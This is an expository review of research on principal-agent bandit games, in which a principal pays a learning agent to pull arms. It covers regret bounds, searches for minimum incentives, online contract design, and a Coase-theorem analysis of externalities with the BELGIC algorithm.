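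Treating a learner as someone who knows the rewards but sometimes makes mistakes made the results worse in four of the five cases. Under this assumption, after only five choices by an epsilon-greedy learner, the robot's beliefs fitted the true rewards less well than before it saw any choices. But the robot's model of learning doesn't have to be exactly right. A robot trained to help epsilon-greedy learners also helped people who used win-stay, lose-shift, Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit.

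Learners whose suggestions carried the most information about the best arm were the easiest to help, and they tended to be less random. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* also proves that no robot can choose well if the suggestions reveal too little about which arm is best.

A principal that pays an agent has a harder problem than this robot, because the agent's choice takes effect. Chan and colleagues test a version closer to this, in which the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. Win-stay, lose-shift is less useful here, because the robot can see what the person would choose only by letting them pull an arm. The trained robot first pulled all the arms evenly so that the person could learn about them, then watched what the person chose, and finally kept pulling the arm it judged best. Like the principal in the game with payments, it drew conclusions only after the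 learner had gained some experience.

All these people are simulated, and real people may not follow any of the rules. They may also care about risk. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), studies this and changes the game so that the robot learns the person's preferences among kinds of reward instead of among arms.

### What an onlooker can learn

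If an observer can neither pay the learner nor pull arms, the precision of the observer's estimates depends on how often the learner tries each arm. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average error below about 1/(16√n) for an arm that the learner tries n times on average, even if the observer knows the learner's algorithm.

Efficient learners therefore reveal less. The best bandit algorithms take a bad arm only about log T times in T rounds. Squaring the length of the game doubles log T, which lowers the principal's smallest achievable error by only about 30%.

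If the learner uses successive elimination, one of the two types of algorithm that Guo and colleagues study, an observer can use its choices to estimate how much worse each dropped arm is than the best. The learner tries every remaining arm equally often and drops an arm once its average is clearly below the leader's. The required difference shrinks according to a known formula as the number of tries grows. In a game of 10,000 rounds, an arm dropped after 1,000 tries must therefore be about 0.27 worse than the best, and one dropped after 2,000 tries about 0.19 worse.

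The observer has to know the formula to do this. Guo and colleagues also consider an estimate that uses only how often the learner took each arm, so the observer doesn't need to know the algorithm. They find that its error does not shrink to zero even in a very long game, because different efficient algorithms take the same bad arm different numbers of times.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, accept a less precise answer so that they don't need to know the algorithm. They infer how much a click is worth to each advertiser from its repeated bids for space next to search results. Economists usually do this by assuming that every bid is a best response to the other bids. This paper assumes only that the advertiser has low regret, meaning that no single fixed bid would have earned it much more over the whole period.

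Suppose an advertiser gets 10 clicks per hundred auctions and pays 5 dollars for them. A higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for 9 dollars, and a lower one 6 clicks for 2 dollars. If the advertiser has no regret, the four extra clicks cannot be worth more than the extra 4 dollars, so a click is worth at most 1 dollar. The four clicks it would have lost with the lower bid must be worth at least the 3 dollars saved, so a click is worth at least 0.75 dollars. If the advertiser may have regret of up to 0.5 dollars per hundred auctions, the range widens to about 0.63 to 1.13 dollars.

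The slack in the game with payments similarly measures how much the agent appears to have given up by its choices. Slack compares each choice with the best one in that round, while the advertiser's regret compares all its bids with one fixed alternative. Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to data from Microsoft's search advertising auctions, where advertisers keep adjusting their bids and the usual assumption that each bid is a best response is doubtful.

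## How much regret does the agent's learning add for the principal?

A principal that pays an informed agent can hold its regret over T rounds to about √(KT), the rate for an ordinary bandit problem with K arms. When the agent is a greedy learner, an algorithm by Liu and Ratliff comes within a logarithmic factor of this rate, so this simple kind of learning adds little. But their benchmark changes with the agent's mistakes, so the regret they measure leaves out part of the loss from the agent's learning. Other learning agents can add more regret. *Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) proves that a principal that knows only that its agent has regret of order √T cannot guarantee itself regret below order T^(3/4).

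### When only the principal learns

The natural baseline is the informed agent in Scheid and colleagues' 2024 paper on incentivized learning. The principal first runs a binary search for each arm's minimum incentive. It offers the midpoint of the range that could still contain the minimum, and the agent's answer halves the range. In the two-arm example, the true minimum for B is 0.2. The agent accepts 0.5 and 0.25, refuses 0.125 and 0.1875, and accepts 0.21875, so after five offers the principal knows that the minimum lies between 0.1875 and 0.21875.

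In a game of 10,000 rounds, 14 offers per arm narrow the range to less than 1/T. The principal then pays the top of the range plus 1/T to avoid ties, so it overpays by at most 2/T per round, or 2 over the whole game. From then on, the agent always takes the arm the principal pays for, so the principal can run any ordinary bandit algorithm on its rewards minus the payments. With UCB, its regret is of order √(KT log T).

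So the principal needs only about K log₂ T rounds of searching to learn the agent's preferences, which is 70 rounds when K = 5 arms and T = 10,000 rounds. Scheid and colleagues also prove that regret grows only like log T if the best arm's combined reward is clearly higher than the others'. In a second version, d numerical features describe each arm, both sides' average rewards are linear in those features, and the available arms can change every round. Regret is then of order d√T log T.

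### Hidden actions can be costly even with informed agents

Regret can be much higher when the principal cannot see the agent's action, even if only the principal has anything to learn. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) studies a principal that posts a payment for each of m possible outcomes. A new agent arrives each round and chooses its best action. The principal sees only the outcome, and knows what each outcome is worth but nothing about the agents or their actions.

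Ai and colleagues prove that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of outcomes. This is T^(2/3) with two outcomes, T^(3/4) with three and T^(10/11) with ten.

The difficulty is that a tiny change in a payment can make agents switch to another action, so a contract very close to the best one may earn much less. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change what agents prefer, which leaves m − 1 payment differences to get right. If the principal divides each of these into steps of size ε, it has about (1/ε)^(m−1) combinations to try. Finer steps bring it closer to the best contract but give it more to explore. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two losses are

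Tε and √(T / ε^(m−1))

and they balance when ε is T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives the rate above.

An ordinary grid of contracts would not achieve this because of the jumps in profit. Ai and colleagues use the fact that raising the payment for one outcome never makes that outcome less likely. They lay their grid over the sum of the payments and the resulting outcome probabilities. Two contracts with nearly equal sums have nearly equal payments and probabilities, so they earn nearly the same profit.

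The rate falls sharply if the principal knows more about the job. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) lets agents choose only between high and low effort. The principal knows how effort affects the outcome, and the only unknown is the agent's cost per unit of effort. If this cost can change arbitrarily from round to round, the best rate is T^(2/3). If it stays the same, the rate is √T. Neither rate depends on the number of outcomes, because the contract affects the agent's choice only through the difference in expected pay between the two actions.

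Poiani and colleagues cite a 2023 lower bound of T^(1−1/(2m+1)) by Zhu and colleagues for general contracts, which is higher than the rate Ai and colleagues achieve. Ai and colleagues find that the proof of that bound counts outcomes inconsistently and treats losses that add up as separate, so it does not establish the bound when m counts every outcome.

None of these agents is learning. A principal that can see which arm the agent takes avoids this difficulty. The remaining question is how much regret the principal incurs when its agent starts out ignorant.

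### Why one search fails with a greedy learner

A learning agent's minimum incentives change as it learns, so the result of one early search goes out of date. If the principal in the two-arm example finds a minimum of 0.5 for B and keeps paying it after the agent's estimates have settled at their true values, it overpays by 0.3 in every round. If it finds 0.05 and keeps offering that, the agent will later refuse every time. In both cases, regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

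Searching again every few rounds doesn't help, because the principal then spends a fixed share of the rounds on test offers. The principal could also pay the agent to sample all arms equally until its estimates become steady, but doing this throughout the game also makes regret grow linearly, because the agent keeps sampling poor arms. Liu and Ratliff therefore have to decide both when to search and how much sampling to pay for.

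They divide the game into phases, each roughly four times as long as the last. The principal keeps a list of active arms, any of which might still have the highest combined reward, and a list of bad arms that it has ruled out. A phase goes as follows:

1. The principal pays the agent to pull each bad arm a moderate number of times.
2. For each active arm, it searches for the minimum incentive, adds a margin and pays that amount for a fixed number of rounds.
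3. It tests each active arm and moves those that fail to the bad list.

With two arms and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives about 3,800 paid pulls per active arm in phase 1, 15,200 in phase 2, 60,800 in phase 3 and 243,000 in phase 4. The number of phases grows only with log T, so the searches take up a very small share of the rounds.

### Paying for bad arms

The principal has to return to arms it has dropped, unlike in standard elimination algorithms, because a bad arm may still be the agent's favourite. If arm A has a lower combined reward than arm B but the agent prefers A, the minimum incentive for B depends on the agent's estimate of A. Each time the agent refuses an offer during a search, it sees another result from A.

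After Z pulls, a single result can move the average by only about 1/Z. Paying for those pulls adds regret of order Z, while an error of 1/Z in the incentive adds T/Z over T rounds. The sum is smallest when Z is about √T. Liu and Ratliff choose the number of pulls this way, using the length of the previous phase in place of T and adjusting for the number of arms on each list. Both sources of regret then stay within order √T, apart from logarithms and factors for the number of arms.

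The principal can always get the agent to pull a given arm by offering slightly more than 1 for it, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent's estimates for any two arms therefore differ by at most 1.

### Searching for a moving target

The principal's search also has to change, because the minimum incentive can move outside the range being searched. Suppose the agent has pulled A 100 times with an average of 0.6, and the minimum incentive for B is 0.199. The principal has narrowed its range to between 0.19 and 0.20, and it offers 0.195. The agent refuses and pulls A, which succeeds. The success raises the agent's estimate of A to about 0.604 and the minimum incentive to about 0.203, which is above the range. An ordinary binary search would keep making offers below 0.20. The agent would refuse them all, and each refusal could raise the minimum further.

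Liu and Ratliff add a check after every refusal, in which the principal immediately repeats the last offer that worked, here 0.20. If the agent accepts, the search continues. If it refuses, the search stops and returns 0.20 plus an allowance for how far the estimates may have moved. They call this check asymmetric because it follows only refusals. The check prevents the effects of many refusals from adding up, which removes a logarithmic factor from the final regret bound. Even with the checks, a search takes at most 40 rounds in a game of a million rounds.

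The search result is accurate only at the moment the search ends. The agent's averages keep moving as the principal pays for more pulls of the active arms, so the principal adds a margin to cover likely movements during the rest of the phase. In the million-round game, the principal pays about 1 in phase 1, and the main part of the margin is 0.25 in phase 2, 0.125 in phase 3 and 0.0625 in phase 4. The margin halves from each phase to the next while the phase becomes four times as long, so the margin's total cost doubles, as expected if regret grows like √T.

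These amounts are large in practice. In phase 4, the margin alone costs about 15,000 for each active arm, whereas a principal overpays an informed agent by at most 2 over the whole game. The two algorithms have nearly the same regret rate, but the rate leaves out these constants.

### Letting the agent compare the arms

To drop an arm, the principal needs to know that the arm's combined reward for both players is too low. It has averages of its own rewards but cannot see the agent's, so it sets payments that lead the agent to compare the combined rewards. For each active arm, the principal offers 1 plus its own average reward from that arm. The agent adds its own estimate to each offer and picks the arm with the largest total, which has the highest combined estimate.

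The principal gives the arm it is testing a small head start and drops the arm if the agent still picks another. Suppose it tests A with a head start of 0.2 when everyone's estimates are correct. It offers 1.4 for A and 1.7 for B. The agent compares a total of 2.0 for A with 2.1 for B and picks B, so A goes on the bad list. With a head start of 0.4, A would have reached 2.2 and stayed active. The head start shrinks from phase to phase, so the tests become stricter as the estimates improve. Each test takes a single round, which costs the principal more than an ordinary round.

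Liu and Ratliff prove that the whole algorithm has regret of order √(KT log(KT)) in a long game. For the lower bound, they note that an informed agent is a special case of their model. Even a principal that knew every minimum incentive would have to find the arm with the highest combined reward, which is an ordinary bandit problem with regret of order √(KT). By this measure, the greedy agent's learning adds at most a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

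The agent's learning may add more regret in easy problems. With an informed agent and a clear gap between the arms, the principal's regret grows only like log T. With a learning agent, Liu and Ratliff's principal cannot achieve this because it keeps paying for pulls of bad arms. They leave open whether another algorithm could.

### Agents that explore, and arms with features

Liu and Ratliff also consider an agent that usually follows its estimates but sometimes takes a different arm for any reason. The agent can do this in round t with probability at most of order √(log t / t), the same limit that Dogan and colleagues put on mistakes. The principal must know the constant in this limit, but it can't tell which choices were exploration.

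The principal therefore repeats each search, about 36 times in a million-round game. With high probability, the agent doesn't explore during at least one of these searches. The principal sorts the results and tries the lowest first, moving up when the agent refuses more often than exploration could explain. It never has to go past the result of a search without exploration, because that result would pass the test. The principal also repeats each elimination test and goes by the majority of the agent's answers.

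The principal's regret rises to order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The agent can now pull a bad arm at any time, not just during a search, so the margin must grow from order 1/Z to order 1/√Z to cover the sampling error in an average of Z pulls. The two terms in the principal's regret become Z and T/√Z, which balance when Z is T^(2/3). The agent's exploration may teach it more about its preferences, but it makes the principal's guarantee worse. Nobody has shown that this increase is necessary. The lower bound is still √(KT), and Liu and Ratliff leave the gap open.

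They obtain a regret bound with the same power of T for a greedy agent when rewards are linear in d features. Searching arm by arm would take too long with thousands of arms, so the principal searches for the weights the agent puts on the features. It picks two arms whose relative value to the agent is most uncertain and offers large payments on both, so that the agent has to choose between them. The agent's choice rules out some possible weights.

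With an informed agent, the principal could discard every possibility that contradicts the agent's choice. A learning agent's weights shift from round to round, so the same strict rule could eventually eliminate every possibility. Liu and Ratliff's principal therefore leaves some room for error when ruling possibilities out. Its regret is of order d^(4/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with a lower bound of √(dT). This gap also remains open.

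Their fourth result is for the agent that Dogan and colleagues assume, which takes its truly best arm except for increasingly rare mistakes. The minimum incentive then stays fixed, so the principal needs no steadying pulls and only a tiny margin. The principal repeats its searches and tries the cheapest result first, which reduces regret to order √(KT), up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while the T^(11/12) from Dogan and colleagues' buffer is about 316,000. The nearly linear rate came from Dogan and colleagues' method, not from the agent's mistakes.

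The table compares these results, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Paper | Agent | Benchmark | Order of regret | Best possible rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheid and colleagues (2024) | Informed | True minimum incentives | √(KT) | Yes |
| Scheid and colleagues (2024) | Informed, d features | True minimum incentives | d√T | Yes |
| Liu and Ratliff | Greedy learner | Agent's current estimates | √(KT) | Yes |
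| Liu and Ratliff | Greedy learner, d features | Agent's current estimates | d^(4/3)T^(2/3) | Open |
| Liu and Ratliff | Greedy learner that also explores | Agent's current estimates | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Open |
| Dogan and colleagues | Truly best arm, with ever rarer mistakes | True minimum incentives, with all offers counted as costs | T^(11/12) | No |
| Liu and Ratliff | Same as Dogan and colleagues | Same as Dogan and colleagues | √(KT) | Yes |
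| Scheid and colleagues (2025) | Worst agent with regret of order √T | True minimum incentives | At least T^(3/4) | Lower bound only |
| Ai and colleagues | Informed, hidden actions, m outcomes | Best fixed contract | T^(m/(m+1)) | Yes |
| Poiani and colleagues | Informed, two hidden actions, changing cost | Best fixed contract | T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Poiani and colleagues | Informed, two hidden actions, fixed cost | Best fixed contract | √T | Yes |

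### What the greedy-learner benchmark leaves out

The benchmark column matters most for the greedy learner. In each round, Liu and Ratliff compare the principal with one who knows the agent's current estimates and pays the minimum incentive that follows from them, rather than with one whose agent knows its true averages.

So a principal that has to pay 0.35 for B because the agent overrates A has no regret by this measure, even if the mistake lasts for the whole game and the principal earns 0.15 less per round than it would with an informed agent. Its regret is also zero when the agent overrates B enough to take it without payment, although the principal then earns 0.2 more per round than with an informed one.

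Liu and Ratliff's algorithm corrects such mistakes over time because it buys pulls of every arm. But it may buy only about √T pulls of an arm that it drops early, so the agent's average for that arm will typically be off by order T^(−1/4). If that arm is the agent's favourite, every payment is off by a similar amount. Over the game, these errors can add up to order T^(3/4), which is more than the regret bound itself.

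These errors go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out over many games if the agent has one clear favourite. They don't cancel out if a dropped arm is nearly tied for favourite, because the minimum incentive depends on whichever arm looks better at the time. The theorem for learning agents therefore shows that the principal does well given the agent's current beliefs, but it gives no √T guarantee relative to an informed agent.

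### Must the principal wait for the agent to learn?

Scheid and colleagues say in their tree paper that a principal cannot learn from an agent that isn't yet responding well, so it must wait before exploring the agent's preferences. They study hierarchies in which an agent may also be the principal of other agents, and they assume that each agent's regret is low over every stretch of the game after an initial learning period.

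A greedy learner may never reach that point. In Liu and Ratliff's example, two arms are worth 0.1 and 0.9 to the agent, and its estimates for both start at zero. The principal pays the agent to pull the worse arm once, and the pull happens to succeed. The agent's average for this arm will fall but never return to zero, so the agent never tries the other arm unless the principal offers a meaningful payment for it. Without that payment, the agent loses 0.8 a round however long the principal waits. An offer of slightly more than 1 for the better arm would get the agent to try it at once.

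So waiting is not always enough, and it is not always necessary. Liu and Ratliff's principal acts from the first round and pays the agent to gain experience it would not have sought out. This takes time, since the principal pays for thousands of pulls before its first elimination test, but the principal controls how long it lasts.

In Scheid and colleagues' analysis, an agent running UCB at the bottom of the hierarchy needs no initial waiting period, because its regret guarantee holds from the start. The wait applies to agents higher up, which are still learning what to offer others. But the principal of a UCB agent has to repeat each test offer to see how often the agent accepts. With two layers and 10,000 rounds, their settings call for 1,000 repetitions of each offer, while a principal with an informed agent would need only one.

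### An agent that uses up its regret allowance

The lower bound of T^(3/4) comes from the same paper. To isolate the effect of the agent's behaviour, Scheid and colleagues consider a principal that already knows which arm it wants and the exact minimum incentive for it. The principal only has to decide how much extra to pay. If the agent accepts, the principal loses the extra amount compared with the benchmark. If the agent refuses, the agent loses the extra amount and the principal loses about 1.

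Take a game of 10,000 rounds and an agent whose regret may be at most √T, or 100. Suppose it refuses the first 1,000 offers in which the extra payment is 0.1 or less, and accepts all other offers that beat its alternative. Its refusals cost it at most 100, so it stays within its allowance. The principal has two ways to respond:

- If it makes at least 1,000 offers with an extra payment of 0.1 or less, it suffers 1,000 refusals and loses about 1,000.
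- If it makes fewer, it pays more than 0.1 extra in over 9,000 rounds and loses more than 900.

Either way, the principal's regret is close to T^(3/4). For T = 10,000, that is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. In general, an agent with regret of order T^κ can raise the principal's regret to order T^((1+κ)/2). An agent with regret of order T^(2/3), which is typical of epsilon-greedy, could therefore raise the principal's regret to order T^(5/6).

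Lin and Chen reach a similar conclusion for a broader class of games in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024). Whatever the principal does, some no-regret agent can limit the principal's average payoff to what it would get from an agent that accepts small losses and, among the options this allows, picks the one worst for the principal. The largest loss this second agent accepts is half the learning agent's average regret per round.

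This leads to the same rate in the game with payments. If the agent's learning allows it to lose δ per round on average, it can refuse a fraction δ/p of the offers that pay p more than needed. The principal then loses about δ/p per round from refusals and p from overpaying, and the total is smallest when p is about √δ. When δ is T^(−1/2), the loss is of order T^(−1/4) per round, or T^(3/4) over T rounds. *Learning to Mitigate Externalities* achieves about this rate against agents whose regret stays low over every stretch of the game.

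This regret is added to the ordinary bandit rate, and a better algorithm for the principal cannot remove it. But the agent in the proof turns down offers it should accept when this hurts the principal most, not because it lacks information. The bound therefore applies when the principal knows nothing about the agent except its total regret. A greedy learner could not behave this way, because it accepts every offer above its current minimum incentive. A principal that knows how its agent learns may therefore do much better than T^(3/4), as it does with Liu and Ratliff's exploring agent under their benchmark.

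## Do payments lead two learners to the best joint outcome?

Payments can bring two learners to the best joint outcome in the long run if the agent learns reliably and doesn't try to manipulate the principal. Scheid and colleagues prove this in *Learning to Mitigate Externalities*, and also prove that without payments, two players who each learn well can still miss the best joint outcome in almost every round. Their work extends the Coase theorem, a classic result about bargaining, to players who don't initially know their own rewards.

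### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often settle externalities by bargaining. If it is clear who holds the legal right, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the outcome with the highest total value, whoever holds the right. Coase's example was cattle that stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. He called the problem "reciprocal" because protecting the farmer harms the cattle-raiser (reproduced by Teaching American History). The law still has to settle who is liable, because otherwise the two have no rights to trade (FindLaw).

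Scheid and colleagues use the example of two firms on a river that sell a good at a fixed price p. Each unit the upstream firm makes pollutes the river and costs the downstream firm α. Left alone, the upstream firm expands until one more unit would cost it p to make. The firms' combined profit is highest if production stops earlier, when one more unit would cost p − α to make.

Suppose p is 10, α is 4, and making q units costs the upstream firm q²/2. It then makes 10 units, which earns it 50 and costs the downstream firm 40. If it made 6 units, it would earn 42 and cost the downstream firm 24, so the total would rise from 10 to 18. The table shows some bargains that achieve the higher total. It leaves out the downstream firm's profit from its own production, which is the same in every row.

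| Who holds the right | Who names the price | Output | Payment | Upstream firm | Downstream firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream, no payments possible | – | 10 | – | 50 | −40 | 10 |
| Upstream | Downstream | 6 | 8 to upstream | 50 | −32 | 18 |
| Upstream | Upstream | 6 | 16 to upstream | 58 | −40 | 18 |
| Downstream | Upstream | 6 | 24 to downstream | 18 | 0 | 18 |

*Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* notes that Coase rejected the assumption that bargaining is free as unrealistic and wanted economists to compare practical alternatives. Scheid and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Danish farmers and waterworks in which the Coase theorem failed, partly because the parties lacked information about each other. They relax only the theorem's assumption that the parties have this information. In their model, offers cost nothing to make and the principal always sees which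 arm the agent took.

### Without payments, good learning can be bad for welfare

In the model, the upstream firm is the agent and the downstream firm is the principal. The agent's average reward μ(a) depends only on its own arm a. The principal now also takes an action b, and its average reward θ(a, b) depends on both choices. Welfare regret is how far the two players' combined reward over the whole game falls short of the best possible total.

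Suppose the agent has a single favourite arm, and the best joint total is higher than anything the pair can reach while the agent takes that arm. (The inequality printed in the paper has a sign error, but the proof uses this condition.) Welfare regret is then linear whenever the agent's own regret is sublinear:

1. Each round in which the agent takes another arm costs it at least g, the gap between its favourite and its second-best arm. If its total regret is R, it takes other arms in at most R/g rounds on average.
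2. In every other round, the agent takes its favourite, and the pair falls short of the best total by at least some fixed amount w.
3. Welfare regret is therefore at least w × (T − R/g), which grows in proportion to T.

In the two-arm example, the agent earns 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B, and the best total is 0.3 higher with B. If the agent's regret over a million rounds is 1,000, it takes B in at most 5,000 rounds. The pair then loses at least 0.3 in each of the other 995,000 rounds, or at least 298,500 altogether.

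The principal can also have low regret, because in the game without payments Scheid and colleagues compare its action only with the best reply to the agent's action. A downstream firm that adapts perfectly to a polluted river has no regret by this measure.

Faster learning doesn't prevent the loss, because it only makes the agent settle sooner on the arm that is worse for the pair. The agent could choose arm B out of generosity, but its own regret would then grow linearly. But if the agent's favourite arm is part of the best joint outcome, the players can reach that outcome without payments.

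### Why the principal's best deal is also the best joint outcome

Now let the principal offer a payment for one arm in each round. If it pays the minimum incentive for arm a and takes action b, it keeps

θ(a, b) + μ(a) − max μ

Here max μ is the agent's average reward from its favourite arm. As in the basic game, the principal therefore does best by maximizing the combined reward, but it now chooses a pair of actions.

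This also connects the players' regrets to welfare. Scheid and colleagues compare the agent in each round with the best arm given the current offer. Because payments can't be negative, this benchmark is never below max μ. The principal's benchmark is the best total minus max μ, so the two benchmarks add up to at least the best total. When the players' actual earnings are added together, the payments cancel out, which gives

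welfare regret ≤ agent's regret + principal's regret

If both players have sublinear regret, welfare regret must be sublinear too. The table shows this for single rounds of the two-arm example, where the principal's benchmark is 0.5.

| Offer for B | Arm taken | Agent's regret | Principal's regret | Welfare regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
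| 0.1 | A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the second row, the overpayment of 0.1 counts as regret for the principal but costs the pair nothing.

### How BELGIC works

Scheid and colleagues' algorithm BELGIC (Bandits and Externalities for a Learning Game with Incentivized Coase) is designed to give the principal sublinear regret when the agent is also learning. It works with any agent algorithm whose regret is, with high probability, at most C × n^κ in any stretch of n rounds in which the payment for each arm stays the same. Here C is a constant and κ is below 1. For UCB, κ is 1/2.

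The algorithm has two phases, with settings α and β that control the length of the batches and the precision of the search:

1. For each arm, the principal runs a binary search for the minimum incentive, as it would with an informed agent, but it repeats each test offer for a batch of T^α rounds.
2. It counts the refusals, cuts the range roughly in half and starts another batch. After about log₂(T^β) batches, the range is at most 3/T^β wide.
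3. It sets the payment for each arm at the top of its range plus a margin.
4. For the rest of the game, it runs a standard bandit algorithm such as UCB. Each option is a pair consisting of an arm to pay for and an action of its own, and its value is the principal's reward minus the payment. The principal ignores rounds in which the agent refused.

The number of refusals is informative because each mistake adds to the agent's regret.

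In a game of 10,000 rounds with α = 3/4, β = 1/4 and C = 1, each batch has 1,000 rounds, the precision 1/T^β is 0.1, and the agent's regret in a batch is at most about 31.6. If an offer is at least 0.1 too high, each refusal adds at least 0.1 to the agent's regret, so the agent can refuse at most 316 times in the batch. If the offer is at least 0.1 too low, each acceptance adds at least 0.1, so the agent can accept at most 316 times and refuses at least 684 times.

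The search for B, whose true minimum is 0.2, might go like this:

| Offer | Refusals out of 1,000 | What the principal can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | The minimum is below 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 250 | The minimum is below 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 480 | The minimum is between 0.1 and 0.3 |

The last batch had more refusals than an offer 0.1 above the minimum would produce, and fewer than an offer 0.1 below it would. The offer must therefore be within 0.1 of the minimum, so the search can stop.

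For this test to work, the number of mistakes the agent can make must be less than half the batch. In a long game, this requires β to be smaller than α(1 − κ). A more precise search needs longer batches, because the agent loses less from each mistake when the error in the offer is smaller.

### Where T^(3/4) comes from

In the second phase, the principal also has to offer a margin p above the minimum, because an agent offered exactly the minimum loses nothing by refusing. Raising p increases overpayment but reduces refusals, as in the lower bound in the previous section. If the agent's regret is of order T^κ, the principal loses about pT to overpayment and T^κ/p to refusals. These losses balance when p is of order T^(−(1−κ)/2), and each is then of order T^((1+κ)/2).

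The table lists all the losses, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for an agent with regret of order √T.

| Source of the principal's regret | Order | With κ = 1/2, α = 3/4, β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Search rounds | T^α | T^(3/4) |
| Imprecise estimates of the minimum | T^(1−β) | T^(3/4) |
| Margin | T^((1+κ)/2) | T^(3/4) |
| Refusals in the second phase | T^((1+κ)/2) | T^(3/4) |
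| Bandit algorithm | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |

The principal's regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Welfare regret has the same bound because the agent's own regret, of order √T, is smaller. In *Mitigating Externalities while Learning*, the slides for the paper, Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the principal's regret to waiting for the agent to learn. Their later work on hierarchies proves a lower bound that rules out a better guarantee for a principal that knows only the order of the agent's regret.

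The constants are a more serious problem than the rate. For a UCB agent, Scheid and colleagues prove the regret condition with C = 8√(K log(KT³)), which is over 60 with two arms and 10,000 rounds. This bound allows so many mistakes that the principal can't use a batch to tell high offers from low ones. With two arms and the settings above, the test starts working only when T reaches about 2 × 10¹⁹. A real UCB agent probably makes far fewer mistakes than the proof allows, so the method may work at a much smaller T, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

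### The simulation

Scheid and colleagues simulate two firms for 5 million rounds, in which the upstream firm chooses among 10 levels of output. The upstream firm's profit is highest at an output of 5, while the two firms' combined profit is highest at 8. The downstream firm therefore gains when the upstream firm produces more, the reverse of the pollution example.

Without payments, both firms run UCB. With payments, the downstream firm runs BELGIC, and Scheid and colleagues report that the upstream firm's choices converge to the social optimum.

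The simulation can't have used the settings from the T^(3/4) result. With 10 arms and 5 million rounds, those settings require six batches of about 106,000 rounds per arm, so the search alone would take 6.3 million rounds. The paper doesn't list the settings it used. The profit formulas also contain a misprint, since the upstream firm's profit as printed is highest at 30, not 5. The experiment illustrates how payments can change the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't test the regret bound.

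### What the agent must be like

The condition on the agent is stronger than ordinary sublinear regret, because it applies to every stretch of the game. A learner could have low regret overall and still make all its mistakes during the principal's search. UCB satisfies the condition because its margins of error only get narrower, so it does no worse in a later stretch than in the first.

Greedy learners don't satisfy the regret condition, because they can get stuck on a worse arm for the rest of the game. Scheid and colleagues list explore-then-commit among the algorithms that qualify, but this is doubtful. Such an agent ignores the offers while it explores, so its regret grows linearly over any stretch within this phase.

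The principal also needs upper bounds on C and κ, which it uses to interpret the refusals and set the margin. If its bounds are too high, it wastes money on long batches and large margins. If they are too low, it may misread the agent's mistakes as preferences, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Scheid and colleagues conclude that the principal "never learns faster" than the agent. This is true of their upper bound, since its exponent, (1 + κ)/2, is always larger than κ, but an upper bound can't show that a principal must do this badly. For example, if the principal earns the same from every arm, it can offer nothing and have no regret, however slowly the agent learns. The lower bound from the hierarchy paper supports the weaker claim that some agents with regret of order T^κ can limit the principal to the slower rate.

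An agent that thinks ahead may have a reason to violate the regret condition by faking its preferences, as in the earlier example where it holds out for 0.45 instead of 0.2. If it does this during the search in a game of 100 million rounds, again with C = 1, it loses about 0.7 million by refusing offers but then gains about 20 million from the higher payments over the rest of the game. The condition excludes this behavior because refusing a good offer for a whole batch causes too much regret in that batch.

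In their slides, Scheid and colleagues list such long-term manipulation as an open question. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a related problem in which the agent has private information and may distort both its actions and its reports to earn more in the long run. The principal has to learn the agent's rewards without ever seeing them.

### Who gets the gain

The best joint outcome may not benefit both players. An informed agent that receives the minimum incentive earns no more than it would without payments, so the principal keeps the whole gain. In the pollution example, the downstream firm pays 8 to avoid damage of 16, and the upstream firm is no better off. A learning agent also receives the principal's margin above the minimum, but this margin shrinks as the game gets longer.

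This division depends on who makes the offer. In the full-information example in the slides, the upstream firm sets a price equal to the downstream firm's entire benefit. With the numbers above, it would charge 16 to cut its output to 6 and would keep the whole gain of 8.

Scheid and colleagues also consider the case where the downstream firm holds the right to choose the upstream firm's arm. The upstream firm then makes the offers and searches for the smallest payment the downstream firm will accept. They argue that the same analysis applies with the roles reversed, which would preserve Coase's claim that the outcome doesn't depend on who holds the right. The downstream firm would then need low regret in every stretch, and it has more to learn because its reward depends on both firms' actions.

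### Longer chains of payment

The result extends to more than two players. In their paper on tree-like games, Scheid and colleagues give the example of a company that pays agents to collect data, and these agents pay data servers to do part of the work. Each player can pay only the players directly below it in the tree, and its reward depends on their actions and its own.

If everyone pays the minimum incentive, the players' individual best earnings add up to the highest possible total for the whole tree. Scheid and colleagues prove that welfare regret is sublinear when all the players learn in this way and nobody manipulates anyone else, so payments between neighbours are enough without a central planner.

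### When actions change the situation

In all these games, each round starts afresh, but some effects last longer than a round. For example, today's pollution may still be in the river tomorrow. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) extends the approach to a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine both the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. The game consists of T episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step, the principal offers payments for the available actions, and the agent chooses an action. The principal could be an insurer, for example, that offers discounts to a client, the agent.

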